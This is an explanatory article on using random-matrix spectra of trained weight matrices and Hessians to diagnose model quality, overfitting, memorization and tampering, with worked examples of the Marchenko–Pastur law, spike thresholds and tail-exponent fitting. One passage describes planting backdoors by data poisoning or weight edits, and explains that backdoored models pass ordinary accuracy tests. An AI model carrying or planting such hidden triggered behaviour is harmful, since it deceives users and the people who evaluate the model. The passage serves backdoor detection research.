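# Random matrix spectra of trained weights and Hessians as model diagnostics

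## What weight spectra and Hessians are, and what a diagnostic should tell us

A neural network computes its answers in layers, and each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a rectangular table called its weight matrix. Training starts with random entries in these matrices and adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. A large layer has millions of entries, too many to read, but its matrix can be summarized by its spectrum, a much shorter list of numbers. Random matrix theory predicts the spectrum of a matrix of pure noise. Departures from that prediction are traces of training, and several research groups use them to judge the quality of a trained network or to look for overfitting and tampering. Other researchers study the Hessian, a matrix that records how the loss curves around the trained weights.

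### A weight matrix and its spectrum

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and the weight matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\-1&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (1, 1) gives the output (4, −4), which is four times as long. The input (1, −1) gives (2, 2), which is twice as long. W stretches every other input by a factor between 2 and 4. These two extremes, 4 and 2, are the singular values of W.

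To find them without guessing the directions, multiply W by its transpose Wᵀ, the same table with rows and columns exchanged:

$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}10&6\\6&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix turns (1, 1) into (16, 16) and (1, −1) into (4, −4). It only rescales those two directions, so they are its eigenvectors, and the factors 16 and 4 are its eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of W. We use WᵀW because most weight matrices are not square, and a rectangular matrix has singular values but no eigenvalues.

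Dividing by N, the number of rows, gives X = WᵀW/N, here with eigenvalues 8 and 2. The empirical spectral density (ESD) is the histogram of these eigenvalues. Some authors don't divide by N, but the choice only rescales the horizontal axis. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, give a realistic example from a layer of LeNet5, a 1998 image classifier that they retrained on handwritten digits. The layer's matrix has 2,450 rows and 500 columns, hence 500 eigenvalues. Most of them form a smooth hump that ends near 3.5, and a few lie far outside it, the largest close to 25. The Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution that independent random entries would produce, fits the hump (the bulk) but not the outliers. In AlexNet, a larger and later network, they found no good fit to that law.

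Two layers can have the same spectrum and compute different things. Exchanging the two rows of W above leaves WᵀW unchanged but swaps the layer's outputs. If we swap the rows for 3 and 8 in the last layer of a digit classifier, the network reports every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3. Accuracy drops by roughly a fifth, but no singular value in any layer changes. A number computed from spectra alone therefore cannot measure accuracy in general. At best it tracks accuracy among networks produced by ordinary training. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* that they expect metrics of this kind to work within certain classes of models, not universally.

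### The Hessian as a table of curvatures

Consider a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a single training example whose input is (2, 1) and whose correct answer is y. The model predicts 2w₁ + w₂, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(2w₁ + w₂ − y)². The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of this loss, one row and one column per weight:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

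Its eigenvalues are 5 and 0. The loss curves steeply upward along the direction (2, 1). Along (1, −2), the two changes cancel, so the prediction stays the same and the loss is flat. If we keep the same weights but replace the example with one whose input is (1, 1), every entry of the table becomes 1 and the eigenvalues become 2 and 0.

That small calculation shows the main practical difference between the two kinds of spectrum, which is what an examiner needs to compute them. Anyone with a weight file can compute its ESDs. A Hessian also requires examples and a choice of loss, and its values depend on which examples the examiner picks. It is also far bigger than the weight matrices, since a network with 8,000 weights has a Hessian with 64 million entries. Of the 28 metrics that Yang and colleagues compare, 16 need no data and 12 do. Two of the 16 measure how far the weights have moved since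 training began, so they also require the initial weights, which an outside examiner may not have.

### What a diagnostic might be asked to find

The obvious measure of a model is its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. Many studies instead predict the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders.

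| Model | Training error | Test error | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| B | 18% | 20% | 2 points |

A model can make half as many errors on new data as another model and still have the larger gap between training and test error. The gap and the test error rank models the same way if every model fits its training data perfectly, because the gap then equals the test error. Image classifiers often come close to a perfect fit, but language models usually don't. Yang and colleagues found that metrics that rank the gap well often put language models in the reverse order of their test errors. A correlation with the gap is therefore not evidence that a metric can pick the better model.

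Memorization concerns individual training examples. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) say a model has memorized specific training data if someone can reconstruct the data by examining the model through any means. They reserve "extraction" for data that reappear in the model's output. They tested 14 language models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim from its opening words. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) treat memorization as a property of the trained model itself and extraction as its observable consequence. If so, it makes sense to look for memorization in the weights, but a histogram of eigenvalues would not necessarily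 show it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) points out that matching output is not always a sign of memorization, because a determined user can get a language model to emit almost any string.

A model with a small generalization gap can still have memorized training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes large models with no significant gap that yielded many training passages word for word. Their average loss was only slightly lower on training text than on new text, but the average hid a few passages with abnormally low loss. Privacy auditors look for subtler leakage using membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, without having to recover its contents. Preen and Smith (2026) note in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* that the gap has long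 served as an easy-to-compute proxy for this risk, and that earlier work found it a poor predictor when the attacker has access to the model's internals.

Corrupted training data are a separate fault. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained one network on handwritten digits with correct labels and another on the same digits with shuffled labels. Both exceeded 99% accuracy on their training sets, but on new digits the first scored 98.3% and the second 9.9%, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. Test accuracy is enough to detect a fault this severe. If only a tenth of the labels are wrong, however, accuracy may fall by an amount that a poor learning rate could equally explain. Identifying bad labels as the cause then requires a measurement that distinguishes between the two.

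Hidden behaviour is even harder to test for. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The main method, according to *ArcGen* (2025), is poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also considers attackers who edit the weights directly. Attackers who use training optimize for both normal answers on clean inputs and the planted answer on triggered ones. A successful backdoor therefore passes an ordinary accuracy test, which is much of the appeal of a method that inspects weights and does not have to guess the trigger.

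The last question is where the weights came from. Most developers don't start from random weights but take a published base model and continue training it on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a tag records the parent model, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) relies on that tag to trace descendants. The tag is self-reported and can be missing. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) hired annotators to record derivations and other details that the site's metadata often omit.

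Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the new matrix minus the old one. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns a correction ΔW = BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow dimension, the rank r, is 8, then B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. *LoRA* (2021) reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable parameters for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. A product BA of rank 8 also has at most eight nonzero singular values, however large the layer. But developers commonly merge the correction into the original weights before use, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. An examiner who receives only the merged matrix W₀ + BA can isolate BA by subtracting W₀ if the base model is available. Otherwise the examiner has only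 the sum, which combines the correction with everything the base model had already learned.

### How studies score a diagnostic

Researchers usually test whether a metric orders models correctly by computing a rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the size of the differences. It ranges from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), with 0 meaning no relation. Suppose a metric orders four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and their accuracies order them 1, 2, 4, 3. Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs of models. The orderings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Spearman's uses squared differences between ranks and gives 0.8 here. With only four models, one swap changes either score substantially, and several comparisons in this literature use model families not much larger than that.

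A study that predicts accuracies in percentage points, rather than only ranking the models, can score its predictions with R², which compares their squared errors with those of always guessing the average. In the leave-one-out form, the formula that predicts each model's accuracy is fitted to all the other models. Suppose three models have accuracies of 70, 80 and 90. Guessing the average, 80, gives a total squared error of 200. Predictions of 72, 79 and 88 give a total of 9, so R² = 1 − 9/200, or about 0.96. Predictions of 90, 80 and 70 give a total of 800, so R² = 1 − 800/200 = −3. A negative R² means that guessing the average would have been more accurate. Loftus reports negative values for two measures built from the largest singular values.

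For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has a backdoor, diagnostics are commonly judged by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty model scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so random guessing gives 0.5. If two faulty models score 8 and 5 and three sound ones score 6, 3 and 2, the faulty model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

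An examiner has to choose a threshold, which the AUC does not provide. In the example, setting the alarm at 7 catches one of the two faulty models (a true positive rate of 50%) and flags no sound ones (a false positive rate of 0). Lowering it to 4 catches both but wrongly flags one sound model in three. The false positive rate matters most when faults are rare. If 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate finds nine of the ten and raises about 100 false alarms. Preen and Smith therefore report both the AUC and the number of training records an attack identifies when it may mistake at most one in a thousand other records for training records.

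### From heavy nuclei to downloaded models

Random matrices entered statistics in 1928 with the work of John Wishart, and physics in the 1950s with Eugene Wigner, as *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) recounts. Wigner wanted the energy levels of heavy nuclei, which are the eigenvalues of a matrix that nobody could write down. He replaced it with a random symmetric matrix because, as *Quantum chaotic systems* (2026) explains, calculating each complicated nucleus separately was hopeless. *Lectures on random matrix theory and symmetric spaces* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the theory described "the general appearance and the degree of irregularity of the level structure"; it could not predict individual levels. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the limiting spectrum of Wishart's matrices, which now serves as the baseline for weights. Network researchers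 look for places where the random model fails, whereas Wigner hoped it would fit.

Hessian histograms came first. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained small networks on 1,000 images of digits and computed the full Hessian. For a network with ten hidden units, it had 7,960 eigenvalues, nearly all clustered around zero, with a few large ones far away. Making the network bigger sharpened the cluster but barely moved the large eigenvalues, whereas replacing the digits with random patterns changed the spectrum. They concluded that the cluster reflects the architecture and the large eigenvalues reflect the data.

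Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney studied the weights themselves in work first circulated in 2018. The journal version, *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021), treats a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal and examines networks that other people had trained and released. In nearly every large modern network they examined, the eigenvalue histogram had a long upper tail where the random baseline has a sharp edge. They proposed that such tails accompany good training, and the exponent α that describes a tail became the best-known number in the field.

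Methods that need only a model's weights have become more appealing as developers disclose less about their data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. *Instella* (2025) notes that without this information, outsiders can hardly check whether test questions leaked into the training set, which would inflate the reported accuracy. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures and found training data among the most opaque subjects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which had all released their leading models' weights, averaged 30 points out of 100.

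## The random baseline: what an untrained matrix looks like

Software usually initializes a weight matrix with independent random entries of equal variance, and the Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law describes the spectrum of such a matrix. Using the law as a baseline requires knowing how strong a learned pattern must be to show up against the noise, and which departures from the law arise without learning.

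### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Let W have N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and let Q = N/M. (A matrix that is wider than it is tall can be transposed first.) The entries must be independent, with mean zero and the same finite variance σ². As N and M grow with Q fixed, the histogram of the eigenvalues of X = WᵀW/N approaches the density

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\sigma^2\left(1\pm Q^{-1/2}\right)^2,$$

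between the edges λ₋ and λ₊, and zero outside them. The entries don't have to be Gaussian, since only their variance enters the formula.

A layer with N = 4096, M = 1024 and σ = 0.02 has Q = 4 and σ² = 0.0004, so the edges are 0.0004 × 0.25 = 0.0001 and 0.0004 × 2.25 = 0.0009. An eigenvalue λ of X corresponds to a singular value √(Nλ) of W, so the singular values run from 0.64 to 1.92. The upper limit also equals σ(√N + √M), which is quicker to compute.

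Real untrained layers fit the law closely. Loftus compared the law with a freshly initialized layer of 784 inputs and 512 outputs. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.006, and no eigenvalue lay beyond the upper edge.

The eigenvalues in the example differ by a factor of nine, even though every entry of W has the same variance, because random columns are only nearly perpendicular. If the columns were exactly perpendicular and equally long, X would be σ² times the identity matrix, and every eigenvalue would equal σ². Each off-diagonal entry of X is an average of N products of independent numbers, so it typically differs from zero by σ²/√N, here one sixty-fourth of σ². These errors are small, but X has about a million of them. The squared deviations of the eigenvalues from σ² add up to the sum of the squared entries of X − σ²I, which is roughly M² × σ⁴/N. Dividing by the number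 of eigenvalues, M, gives a variance of σ⁴/Q and therefore a standard deviation of σ²/√Q, or half the average eigenvalue in this example.

The spread is widest for square matrices, where the law covers the range from 0 to 4σ². Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, gives a typical 10-by-10 case with σ² = 1, in which the eigenvalues range from 0.003 to 3.07. Someone who didn't know the theory could easily mistake the largest eigenvalue for evidence of real structure.

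Symmetric matrices have a different baseline, Wigner's semicircle law. If an n-by-n symmetric matrix has independent entries on and above the diagonal, with mean zero and variance σ², its eigenvalues divided by σ√n approach the density √(4 − x²)/(2π) between −2 and 2 as n grows. With n = 1024 and σ = 0.02, the unscaled eigenvalues fill the range from −1.28 to 1.28. Hessians are always symmetric, unlike most weight matrices, but the bulk of a real Hessian's spectrum follows neither law.

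### When a learned pattern becomes visible

The simplest pattern that training could add to W is a rank-one matrix θuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length one. It turns the input v into the output θu and ignores every input perpendicular to v. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived the largest singular value of the sum W + θuvᵀ. For large matrices, it approaches

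$$s=\frac{\sqrt{(\theta^2+N\sigma^2)(\theta^2+M\sigma^2)}}{\theta}\quad\text{if }\theta>\sigma(NM)^{1/4},$$

and otherwise stays at the noise edge, σ(√N + √M). In the example, the threshold is 0.02 × 45.25 ≈ 0.905. Their theorem also gives the squared overlap between the pattern's directions and the top singular vectors, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Signal strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with v (1,024 entries) | Squared overlap with u (4,096 entries) |
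|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A weak pattern doesn't show up in the spectrum because the matrix stretches v less than noise alone stretches some other directions. Noise alone stretches v by about σ√N = 1.28. The pattern adds a nearly perpendicular piece of length θ, so with θ = 0.5 the total is √(1.28² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.37, while noise stretches some other directions by up to 1.92. With θ = 2 the total is 2.37, which is past the edge at 1.92, and tilting v slightly towards directions that the noise stretches more brings the maximum to 2.49.

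The threshold is named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who established it for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. They stated it in terms of variances. An outlier appears if the variance along some direction exceeds σ²(1 + 1/√Q), which is 1.5σ² in the example. The noise eigenvalues reach 2.25σ², so a direction can have well above the average variance and still be hidden in the bulk.

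A layer without outliers may therefore still have learned something. The hidden pattern with θ = 0.5 can even determine most of what the next layer receives. Suppose the next layer uses only the output's component along u. When the input is v, the noise contributes a random number with standard deviation σ = 0.02, and the pattern contributes 0.5, which is 25 times as much. The pattern is hidden in the spectrum because the spectrum's edge depends on the noise in its strongest direction, whereas the next layer receives only the noise along u.

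Johnstone describes a 1989 finance simulation in which the hidden structure was known. An economist named Brown built share returns from four common factors plus noise, with parameters matched to the New York Stock Exchange. With 80 time periods and 50 to 200 shares, only the largest factor stood out. The economist Harding later explained that the other three factors lay below the threshold, so analyzing the largest eigenvalues could not have been expected to reveal them.

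These formulas assume that u and v are independent of the noise. Training doesn't guarantee that, because the gradients that create the pattern depend on the initial weights. The threshold of 0.905 is therefore best taken as a guide to the size of a detectable pattern.

A pattern can also be strong enough to detect but too distorted to recover. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) asked which singular values to keep when reconstructing a low-rank signal from noisy data. The best cutoff lies above the noise edge, because the singular vectors of a barely visible outlier point too far from the true directions. For a square matrix, keeping a component just past the edge causes about five times as much error as dropping it. In the 4096-by-1024 example, their cutoff is 2.25, compared with an edge of 1.92. An examiner can treat an outlier at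 2.1 as evidence of structure, but shouldn't rely much on its singular vectors.

### How far past the edge is far enough

The MP edge is exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the edge and sometimes exceeds it by chance. Johnstone considers a 10-by-10 noise matrix with σ² = 1, whose edge is 4. Its largest eigenvalue is 4.25 or more about 6% of the time, so a value of 4.25 would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

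The Tracy–Widom distribution describes these fluctuations. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, gives a version that works well for small matrices. With a = √(N − ½) and b = √(M − ½), the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW is approximately

$$\sigma^2\left[(a+b)^2+(a+b)\left(\frac1a+\frac1b\right)^{1/3}t\right],$$

where t is a random number from the Tracy–Widom distribution. Its median is −1.27, and it exceeds 2.02 only 1% of the time. For the example, these values give a median largest singular value of 1.915 and a 1% cutoff of 1.927. The outlier at 2.49 is far beyond the cutoff. A pattern with θ = 1 has an expected position of 1.929, almost exactly at the cutoff, so the test would often miss it even though θ is above the threshold.

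Ma checked the approximation on 40,000 simulated matrices of each size. The largest eigenvalue passed the nominal 1% cutoff 1.1% of the time for 100-by-25 matrices, and 1.2% of the time even for 2-by-2 matrices. The simulated entries were Gaussian, but *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (2008) notes that the same limit holds for a much wider class of noise.

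Large language models have hundreds of weight matrices, so the significance level must also account for the number of tests. At the 1% level, 200 matrices of pure noise would produce about two false outliers on average. Keeping the chance of any false outlier across all 200 to 1% requires testing each matrix at roughly the 0.005% level.

### Estimating the noise level

All of these cutoffs depend on σ, which an outside examiner has to estimate. Loftus estimated it from the weights before training. Developers seldom release those weights, and the estimate can be too high if training has since shrunk the noise, as weight decay (a routine pull of all weights towards zero) tends to do.

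The standard deviation of the trained entries is an easy estimate of σ, but it counts learned structure as noise. Suppose the example matrix contains ten strong patterns, each with θ = 20. Their squared strengths add up to 4,000, while the squared noise entries add up to about 1,678. The estimate of σ rises from 0.02 to 0.037, and the apparent edge rises from 1.92 to 3.53. An additional pattern with θ = 2 would have a singular value of 2.49, which is above the true edge but below the apparent one, so it would be mistaken for noise.

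Gavish and Donoho avoid this problem by using the median singular value, which a few outliers barely change. They divide it by √(N m), where m is the median of the MP law for σ = 1. The value of m depends on the shape of the matrix. It is 0.6528 for a square matrix, as *ScreeNOT* (2020) also notes, and about 0.916 when Q = 4. In the example, the ten strong patterns shift the median by at most ten places among 1,024 singular values. The method assumes that most singular values come from noise, so the median no longer measures σ if training has reshaped the whole bulk.

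Using the wrong constant can create hundreds of false outliers. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outliers in 11 language models. They estimated the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + Q. For a square matrix, this divisor is 2 instead of the 0.6528 required by the MP law, so the estimate is about a third of the correct value. With the usual edge formula, it would classify 31% of the singular values of pure noise as outliers, or about 1,290 in a 4096-by-4096 matrix. They report an average of 1,392 outliers for the value matrices (one of the four kinds in an attention layer) of Meta's Llama 2 7B.

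The same rule would flag only about 140 singular values in a 4096-by-1024 noise matrix. The value matrices of Llama 3 8B have this narrower shape because groups of attention heads share them, and their average count falls to 219. In one of their main comparisons, Dewage and colleagues attribute the drop to a different balance of signal and noise under this design, but the change of shape alone would produce a similar drop in untrained matrices.

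### Shuffling a trained matrix

Randomly shuffling the entries of the trained matrix and recomputing its spectrum also gives a baseline. Prakash and Martin (2025) use this method in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* and fit σ to the bulk of the shuffled matrix's spectrum.

Shuffling keeps every entry value, so it preserves the mean, the variance, the largest entries and the sum of the squared singular values. It destroys correlations between rows or columns and low-rank patterns spread over many entries. If the original matrix has an outlier in its spectrum and the shuffled copies don't, the outlier comes from how the entries are arranged.

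This baseline has the same weakness as the standard deviation. Shuffling the matrix with ten strong patterns spreads their energy over all the entries and yields an edge of about 3.53, so the pattern at 2.49 again goes undetected. Shuffling also erases differences in scale between columns, so a matrix of independent noise with columns of unequal scale can differ from its shuffled copies even without correlations. Shuffling within each column preserves those scales.

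Outliers that survive shuffling must come from the entry values, such as a non-zero mean or a few very large weights. Prakash and Martin call these outliers correlation traps and associate them with overfitting.

### Departures that have innocent causes

Pure noise can depart from the MP law if it violates one of the law's assumptions. Suppose one column of the example matrix has a standard deviation of 0.04 and all the others have 0.02. Its variance is four times that of the others, well above the 1.5 times needed for an outlier. It produces a singular value near 2.66, which is larger than the one from the real pattern with θ = 2. Developers can cause this before training by initializing parts of a layer at different scales. Correlated noise also moves the edge, and *ScreeNOT* derives a cutoff for that case with a much more complicated formula.

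A small shift in the mean can also create an outlier. Adding a constant c to every entry adds a rank-one pattern of strength c√(NM). In the example, this strength exceeds the threshold once c reaches 0.00044, or 2.2% of σ. Subtracting the average entry before computing the spectrum removes this effect.

Developers sometimes initialize a layer with a random orthogonal matrix, whose entries aren't independent. Its singular values are all equal, so it has no MP bulk even before training. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the detection threshold is then zero. If all the singular values are 1, a pattern with θ = 0.5 moves one of them up to 1.28 and another down to 0.78, and any weaker pattern also leaves a visible pair. Whether a learned change is visible in the spectrum can therefore depend on how developers initialized the network.

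The weights of a convolutional layer, the standard component of image classifiers, form a four-dimensional array, which the examiner has to rearrange into one or more matrices. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3-by-3 filters can become a single 576-by-64 matrix, for which Q = 9 and the upper edge is 1.78σ², or nine 64-by-64 matrices, for which the upper edge is 4σ². An eigenvalue of 3σ² is an outlier in the first arrangement but ordinary noise in the second. A comparison between networks is therefore meaningful only if the examiner rearranges their weights in the same way.

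Small layers have too few eigenvalues to show a reliable shape. The last layer of a ten-class classifier has only ten, and Loftus looked for spectral signatures only in layers with at least about 50.

Heavy-tailed entries, a few of which are far larger than the rest, cause the departure that looks most like learning. A single entry of size w is a rank-one pattern of strength w, so in the example one weight larger than 0.905, about 45 times σ, creates an outlier. Gaussian noise essentially never produces such a weight, but heavy-tailed noise can produce many. Johnstone reports that with Cauchy-distributed entries, whose variance is infinite, the largest eigenvalues no longer follow the Tracy–Widom distribution. They spread out as unusually large independent numbers would, and the histogram has a long upper tail even though the entries are uncorrelated. Shuffling the entries helps identify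 this cause, because a tail that comes only from their sizes remains afterward.

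## Measuring heavy tails and computing data-free quality metrics

The spectrum of the LeNet5 layer described earlier has a Marchenko–Pastur bulk and a few outliers, whereas the spectra of AlexNet's layers fit that law badly. Martin and Mahoney sorted such spectra into five phases plus one pathological case. They describe the long tails of the later phases with an exponent, α. Most of the metrics in this field combine α with the size of the largest eigenvalue.

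### The 5+1 phases

The phases run from a learned signal too weak to see above the random noise to one that swamps it.

| Phase | What the ESD shows | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The MP law fits the whole histogram | None, since there is no tail |
| Bleeding-out | A small shelf of eigenvalues lies just past the edge | None |
| Bulk plus spikes | A few eigenvalues lie far beyond a sharp edge | None |
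| Bulk decay | The edge blurs, and the bulk runs into a long tail | Left to future work |
| Heavy-tailed | No MP curve fits, and the tail follows a power law | Below 2 (very heavy) or 2 to 4 (moderately heavy) |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero, and one or a few very large ones dominate | None |

The first three phases correspond to learned patterns below, near and well above the detection threshold from the previous section. Martin and Mahoney saw learning below this threshold in small networks that they trained with very large batches. The networks' accuracy was well above zero, but their spectra still looked random.

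The histogram just above the edge is convex in bulk decay and concave in bleeding-out. The first fully connected layer of AlexNet shows bulk decay. In the heavy-tailed phase, the spectrum resembles that of a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries. The actual entries need not be heavy-tailed, because correlations between ordinary entries can produce the same spectrum. Rank collapse is a sign of excessive regularization, and Martin and Mahoney induced it with an extreme penalty on the size of the weights.

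A layer doesn't have to go through all the phases. One 4096-by-384 layer in a small version of AlexNet went from random-like to bulk plus spikes within a few epochs (passes through the training data) and stayed there. Martin and Mahoney obtained all five main phases in the same network by reducing the batch size from 500 to 2.

The phase labels involve some judgment. For AlexNet, Martin and Mahoney chose the best MP curve by eye. They also track the phases with the MP soft rank, which is the bulk edge divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is 1 for pure noise and about 3.5/25 = 0.14 for the LeNet5 layer, and they set it to 0 if no MP curve fits. But it also depends on where the analyst places the edge.

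### Fitting the tail exponent

A power law has density proportional to λ^(−α), so on log-log axes it is a straight line with slope −α. The first check is therefore to plot the histogram on those axes. KDnuggets' *Power Laws in Deep Learning* (2018) shows such a plot for AlexNet's last layer. It is straight only in the middle, from about 1 to 100, and the article warns that a power law is harder to establish than it seems.

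Martin and Mahoney then use a procedure by the statisticians Clauset, Shalizi and Newman:

1. Take each eigenvalue in turn as a candidate for λ_min, the start of the tail, and ignore everything below it.
2. Estimate α from the remaining eigenvalues by maximum likelihood.
3. Compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the tail and that of the fitted power law. Keep the candidate with the smallest D.
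4. Check the fit by drawing many artificial samples from the fitted power law and repeating the procedure on each. If nearly all of them have a smaller D than the real tail, reject the power law. Otherwise, compare it with other distributions.

The estimate in the second step has a simple formula. Above λ_min, the density must integrate to 1, which makes it (α − 1)/λ_min × (λ/λ_min)^(−α). The log-likelihood of n eigenvalues is then n ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), plus a constant. Setting its derivative to zero gives

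$$\alpha = 1+\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

Suppose λ_min = 1 and the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8. Their logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.10 and 2.08, which add up to 4.46, so α = 1 + 5/4.46 ≈ 2.12. The largest eigenvalue contributes almost half of this sum. If we drop it, the sum falls to 2.38 and α rises to 1 + 4/2.38 ≈ 2.68.

The fitted power law puts 18% of the tail below 1.2, where the sample has no values. This is the largest gap, so D ≈ 0.18. Five values drawn from a true power law would often have a larger D, so the check gives no reason to reject the fit.

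A single stray eigenvalue can have a similar effect on α. In 2023, Inoreader's *Thoughts on applied AI and machine learning*, a feed of Martin's blog, announced an option to clip the largest eigenvalues to make α more reliable. Analysts who use it should say so, because clipping alone can change α by more than the difference in α between two models.

### Five numbers for the same tail

Authors describe the same tail with different exponents. The table converts α = 2.12 into the common alternatives.

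| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the eigenvalue density | α | 2.12 |
| Exponent for the share of eigenvalues above λ | α − 1 | 1.12 |
| Reciprocal of that exponent | 1/(α − 1) | 0.89 |
| Exponent of the singular-value density | 2α − 1 | 3.24 |
| Exponent μ of random entries that would produce this tail | 2(α − 1) | 2.24 |

The last conversion is unreliable at realistic matrix sizes. Martin and Mahoney found that it works well for μ below 2, but that finite size distorts it between 2 and 4. For example, the last layer of AlexNet has α = 3.02, which would imply μ ≈ 4, but its histogram resembles that of a random matrix with μ = 2.5.

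The Hill estimator causes a similar confusion. In statistics it usually estimates α − 1 or its reciprocal, but network researchers often add 1 so that the result is α. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, write it as

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_{(i)}/\lambda_{(k+1)})},$$

where λ₍₁₎ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on. This is the maximum-likelihood formula with the (k + 1)th largest eigenvalue as λ_min. With k = 4, the five eigenvalues above give 2.13. The practical difference is that the analyst fixes k in advance, whereas the Clauset procedure searches for the threshold that fits best. Hu and colleagues prefer the Hill version because earlier studies found it more reliable for adjusting how individual layers train.

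### Shape and scale

Multiplying every weight in a layer by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100. This changes the histogram's scale but not its shape. The table shows which metrics respond, using the same five eigenvalues as the whole spectrum of a small layer. Logarithms are base 10.

| Metric | Formula | Original layer | Weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Fitted exponent | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ_max | 1.96 | 1.96 |
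| Log spectral norm | log λ_max | 0.90 | 2.90 |
| Log Frobenius norm | log Σλᵢ | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| α-hat | α log λ_max | 1.92 | 6.16 |
| Log α-norm | log Σλᵢ^α | 2.00 | 6.25 |

α and the stable rank measure shape, and the two norms measure scale. Stable rank is a rough count of the directions that matter. It equals the number of eigenvalues if they are all the same size, and approaches 1 if one of them dominates. Matrix entropy is another shape measure, which is near 1 for random matrices, but it barely moves in training. In a small network that Martin and Mahoney trained, the entropy of one layer fell from about 0.92 to just under 0.91 while its stable rank halved.

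α-hat and the log α-norm mix shape with scale. They are close because raising the eigenvalues to the power α makes the largest one dominate the sum, and the logarithm of λ_max^α is α log λ_max.

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, introduced α-hat, the average of α log λ_max over a network's layers. They expect better models to have lower values. To link α to older complexity measures based on the norms of weight matrices, they propose that α log λ_max is approximately the log of the squared Frobenius norm. Their derivation covers square random matrices with α near 1. For larger α, they rely on simulations and on the correlation between the two quantities in trained networks.

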